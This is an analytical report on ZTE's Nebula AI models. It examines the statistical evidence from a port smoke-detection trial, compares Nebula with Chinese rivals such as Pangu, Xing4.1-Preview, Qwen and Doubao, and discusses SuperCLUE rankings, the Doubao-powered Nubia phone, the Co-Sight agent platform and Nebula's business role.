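Thirty smoke videos are too few to establish a miss rate below 1%. One miss would already be 3.3%, so the reported result must mean that the system missed none. A system that misses 9% of fires would still have about a 6% chance of missing none in 30 videos, so by the usual 95% standard, a perfect score rules out only miss rates above roughly 10%. To support a rate below 1%, ZTE would have needed about 300 smoke videos with no misses.

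The false-alarm figure also comes from a small sample. With 35 smoke-free videos, a rate below 5% means at most one false alarm. The true rate could still be as high as about 13% if there was one, or 8% if there were none.

ZTE's claimed accuracy of "above 90%" is also oddly low, since no misses and at most one false alarm would mean at least 64 correct answers out of 65, or 98%. ZTE may have been cautious, or it may have calculated some of the rates from individual frames or other footage. It is also unclear whether the test videos were separate from the training material, which included staged smoke at the site and images the system had previously got wrong.

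The trial suggests that the system works in the conditions ZTE tried. ZTE says the system has entered production and is being installed at several Chinese ports, with China Telecom supplying the cloud platform. Records from those ports could establish its error rates, but no port operator is known to have published such records.

There is less evidence for ZTE's water-management model. 环球网 listed water among the fields where Nebula was already in wide use in August 2024, but ITU lists no testbed or pilot in its entry for a hydrology model built on Nebula.

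## How does Nebula compare with models from other Chinese companies?

ZTE discloses less about Nebula than most comparable Chinese companies do about their models, and outsiders have fewer ways to try it. One Nebula model did well in an outside ranking in 2025, and a ZTE phone agent came first in another in 2026. Yet ZTE uses other companies' models in some of its products, including its best-known AI phone.

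The clearest difference is in published weights, the parameter values a model has after training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run, test and adapt the model. The table describes late 2026 unless a cell gives another date, and "unconfirmed" means there is no reliable public figure.

| Company and model | Published weights | Size | Training chips | Public access | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
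| ZTE, Nebula | None known for the main models | 2B to 80B, range only | Undisclosed | Through ZTE phones, no public API known | SuperCLUE, second overall in 2025, score unconfirmed |
| Huawei, Pangu | Yes, since 2025 | 7B, 72B and 718B (2025) | Huawei Ascend | Huawei's cloud | Unconfirmed for 2026 |
| China Telecom, Xing 4 | Yes | 29B and 285B | Huawei Ascend | API | No scores yet for the 285B model |
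| China Mobile, Jiutian | Some small models | Unconfirmed for the largest | Unconfirmed | Own online platform | Unconfirmed for 2026 |
| Alibaba, Qwen | Yes, for many models | Given for the open models | Unconfirmed | Chatbot and API | SuperCLUE, 61.61, tied first in China, November 2026 |
| ByteDance, Doubao | Not for the main models | Undisclosed for the main models | Unconfirmed | Chatbot and API | SuperCLUE, 62.96, tied first in China, May 2025 |
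| DeepSeek, V4-Pro | Yes | 1.6 trillion, 49B active | Unconfirmed | Chatbot and API | Earlier V3.2 in ZTE's TeleCom-Bench |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | Yes | 744B | Unconfirmed | Chatbot and API | Earlier GLM-4.7 in ZTE's TeleCom-Bench |

Huawei is the closest match to ZTE, since it also sells network equipment, servers and phones. It trains its Pangu models on its own Ascend processors, so the models also serve as advertising for the chips. Nebula can't serve that purpose for ZTE, which designs networking chips but uses other companies' graphics processors (GPUs) in its AI servers.

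Publishing a model's weights also lets outsiders check it. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared the weights of a Pangu model with those of Alibaba's Qwen and alleged copying, which Huawei denied. Nobody can run that comparison on the main Nebula models. Huawei doesn't rely on Pangu alone. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, a group including Huawei further trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend chips.

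The network operators are ZTE's customers, but they also develop their own models. China Mobile, ZTE's main partner for the telecom model, has the Jiutian family. It also runs 焕新社区, the open-source platform where ZTE released its six models in 2025, as 环球网 reported.

Other developers also build on the work of companies with widely used models, which is further evidence in those companies' favour. *China Science Daily* reported in September 2026 that the Shanghai AI Laboratory had based a research agent on GLM-5.2 and that another group, Nex-AGI, had based its largest model on V4-Pro. No outside developer is known to have built a model on Nebula.

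ZTE built its published telecom model, NTele-R1, on a DeepSeek model, which was itself an Alibaba model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its own R1. ZTE-AIM's *Achieving Superior Performance over Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B* reports that this starting model scored 64.17% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, while ZTE's version scored 82.5% and Qwen3-32B scored 78.75%. The improvement over the starting model is large, but the lead over Qwen3-32B is only about one problem out of 30, and the competition doesn't test knowledge of telecoms.

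### Xing4.1-Preview

China Telecom has shown with its newest model how much a company in ZTE's industry can disclose. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a November technical report from its Xingchen AGI Lab, describes the 285-billion-parameter design. The lab trained the model on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards with MindSpore, Huawei's software for building AI models. Later that month, Faisal (2026) reported that the weights were on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*. The Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use.

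Xing4.1-Preview is a "mixture of experts" model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model selects eight of them, plus one that it always uses. It therefore uses only 17 billion of its 285 billion parameters, about 6%, to process each token. This reduces computation, but the computer still needs enough memory for all the parameters.

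The lab also says the Ascend 910C shaped the design. The chip multiplies matrices quickly but is slower at other calculations and at moving data in and out of memory. Each layer adds some of that slower work, so the lab compared a 60-layer version with a 45-layer version that had larger experts. It chose the 45-layer version, which generated text 11% faster and trained about 10% faster.

For long documents, the lab combined two methods that limit how much earlier text the model uses at each step. In a Huawei simulator, the model processed prompts 4.68 times as fast as the baseline with both methods, but the lab warns that simulated results may be higher than measurements of a full working system.

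All these results concern speed. When Faisal wrote, China Telecom had published no scores for the quality of Xing4.1-Preview's answers, but it promised to publish them with the official release. Its earlier TeleChat3 models, also trained on Huawei chips, still trailed leading American models on important tests, according to KrASIA's *China Telecom trains AI models on Huawei chips*. It isn't yet possible to say whether Xing4.1-Preview is better or worse than Nebula.

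ZTE has published almost none of the same details. It gives a size range but doesn't say whether its larger models use a mixture-of-experts design, how much text they can take in at once, or how many chips trained them. It came closest to naming its hardware in December 2025, when its chief development officer, Cui Li, showed a chart of the coding model's move from "NV" to "BR", probably Nvidia and Biren, a Chinese chip designer. ZTE may have switched chips only for running the finished model, which is much easier to move than training.

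### Outside rankings

The rankings ZTE cites for Nebula come from SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark for language models. ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models* (2024) describes the people behind it as university researchers, many from Westlake University. In its 2025 annual report, ZTE said its "R&D large model", meaning the coding model, had come first in reasoning and second overall. Cui Li called the model Nebula-coder and said it had won a gold medal for reasoning.

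ZTE did not give the version, the score, the date or the number of competitors, and no known outside source gives them. The result may come from SuperCLUE's May 2025 round. SenseTime (2025) reported that its SenseNova V6 and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro tied for first place in China in that round, with 62.96 points, but did not mention ZTE.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in that round, whichever it was. On 18 November 2026, SuperCLUE ranked Alibaba's Qwen4-Max (61.61 points), Kimi K3.1 Pro (61.46) and Tencent's Hy4 (61.01) joint first in China, according to 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026), which does not mention Nebula. Qwen4-Max scored 18.39 points more than the previous version, from September. The top score is slightly lower than in May 2025, almost certainly because SuperCLUE has made its questions harder, so a 2025 score for Nebula would not be comparable.

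Small differences in these rankings mean little. SuperCLUE treats models less than one point apart as tied, and parts of the test appear to be short. Qwen4-Max and Hy4 both scored 57.69% on programming with agents, 15.38 points more than their predecessors, which had run out of time on 69.23% and 26.92% of tasks. All four figures fit a test of 26 tasks, each worth almost four points.

ZTE's phone agent, a program that reads the screen and taps through apps for the user, came first in SuperCLUE's June 2026 ranking with 91.29 points and led on every measure, according to ITBear科技资讯's *SuperCLUE6月榜单揭晓 中兴gui手机智能体总分夺冠 领跑手机助手领域* (2026). Z.ai and Alibaba were among the companies ranked below it. ITBear also reports that ZTE used a 27-billion-parameter model it developed itself. This is probably a version of Nebula-GUI, the name Cui Li gave to ZTE's model for phones and other devices, though ITBear's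 coverage does not use that name.

This is the strongest outside result for any ZTE model, but in a narrow field. The result is for a complete agent tuned for particular phone tasks, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would handle coding or network faults.

### The Nubia phone

On 15 July 2026, a month after that ranking, the CAC published the filings of seven generative AI services that run on phones. One came from ZTE's phone brand, Nubia, and was called 努比亚豆包手机大模型, the "Nubia Doubao phone model". It is named after Doubao, a family of models and a popular chatbot from ZTE's competitor ByteDance.

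Nubia developed the phone, the NaviX Ultra, with ByteDance's Doubao team, according to TechNode's *Nubia’s Doubao-powered AI agent phone clears network access approval* (2026). It went on sale in September, starting at 5,999 yuan. TechNode's *Nubia NaviX Ultra, the second-generation Doubao Phone, launches from RMB 5,999* (2026) calls it the first mass-market device with the consumer version of the Doubao Phone Assistant. When the owner makes a request that involves several apps, the assistant plans the steps, operates the apps and corrects its mistakes.

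ZTE therefore supplies the phone and its operating system, and ByteDance supplies the assistant that people buy the phone for. The model behind the assistant is very probably ByteDance's too, given the name on the filing, although the CAC's notice doesn't identify who trained it. Nebula may handle smaller features of ZTE's phone operating system, but there is no public account of which ones it handles on the NaviX Ultra.

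ZTE's own phone agent had just come first in a test of this kind of work, so a lack of ability doesn't easily explain the choice of Doubao. Size may be part of the reason. Even when heavily compressed to half a byte per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 13.5 gigabytes, more than the 12 gigabytes of memory in the cheapest NaviX Ultra. ZTE's agent would therefore have to run mostly on servers, and ByteDance already runs an assistant for a very large number of people. Chinese phone buyers also know the Doubao name but not Nebula.

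Another example is an internet gateway for businesses that ZTE developed with China Telecom. According to ZTE's annual report, it has a DeepSeek model built in. In consumer products, ZTE therefore seems to treat Nebula as one possible component and to use another company's model if that will sell better.

### Co-Sight

ZTE's agent platform, Co-Sight, has had more publicity than the Nebula models. ZTE's chair, Fang Rong, mentioned Co-Sight but not Nebula in her letter to shareholders for 2025. According to the annual report, Co-Sight ranked first among open-source frameworks on GAIA, a test in which an AI assistant answers practical questions by searching the web, reading files and using other tools. Cui Li said in December 2025 that Co-Sight had stayed near the top of GAIA for three months and had led for two months on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic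 fields.

ZTE's annual report and Cui Li's speech do not name the language models that Co-Sight used for these results. The same agent framework scores higher with a better model, and many developers combine models from several companies, so the GAIA ranking is not evidence that Nebula performs well until ZTE names the models.

### A product line or a sales aid?

ZTE presents Nebula as a product line with its own research, industry versions and customers. Some evidence supports this and suggests that Nebula is more than a brand name. Cui Li said that more than 30,000 ZTE developers had used the coding model over nearly three years, and that the number of tokens it processed had quadrupled in a year. In its annual report, ZTE also lists work for a coal mine, the Qingdao metro and the agency that monitors the Yangtze's water levels.

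ZTE doesn't report Nebula as a separate business. It divides its revenue by type of customer, and no sales figure for the models is known. Its revenue from computing products alone is also unconfirmed. Sales to governments and businesses, about 37 billion yuan in 2025, include servers and much else, and server sales to telephone companies are counted separately.

ZTE's revenue rose by 10% in 2025, but its net profit fell by a third, to 5.6 billion yuan. Fang blamed the industry's investment cycle and changes in the mix of what ZTE sells. Fang calls computing the company's "new engine" for growth, but warned that AI computing would take time to become a self-sustaining business.

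ZTE's main new computing product of 2026 is the OEX "supernode", launched at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 17 July. A supernode links dozens of GPUs or more so closely that they work almost as one machine. This helps mixture-of-experts models, whose experts sit on different GPUs that must exchange data for every token. OEX plugs its computing and switching boards directly into each other, while many other systems connect them with cables. It also works with GPUs from several manufacturers, according to 凤凰网科技's *中兴发布OEX超节点新品* (2026).

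In an August interview with 21世纪经济报道, a business newspaper, ZTE's chief product-planning scientist, Wang Weibin, said the company hopes to sell the system to customers who want more tokens per second at a lower cost, because agents may call a model dozens or hundreds of times for one task. Wang said the design drew on ZTE's years of building core routers. He did not present Nebula as a reason to buy the system, and a customer could run Qwen or DeepSeek on it just as well. ZTE's software for training and running models already supports more than 200 models.

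The telecom model is tied more closely to ZTE's older business. Zheng and colleagues present it as part of AIR Net, ZTE's package for automating networks, and the most natural buyer is an operator with ZTE base stations. ZTE has an advantage here that Alibaba or DeepSeek would find hard to copy, because it knows its own equipment and has the fault records to train on.

On this evidence, Nebula mainly helps ZTE sell networks and computing equipment and makes ZTE's engineers more productive. The industry projects are also real business, but ZTE usually supplies the model with its own software, servers or networks, so it is hard to tell how much customers pay for the model itself. ZTE's account would be much stronger with a published price, a public API or a revenue figure for the models.
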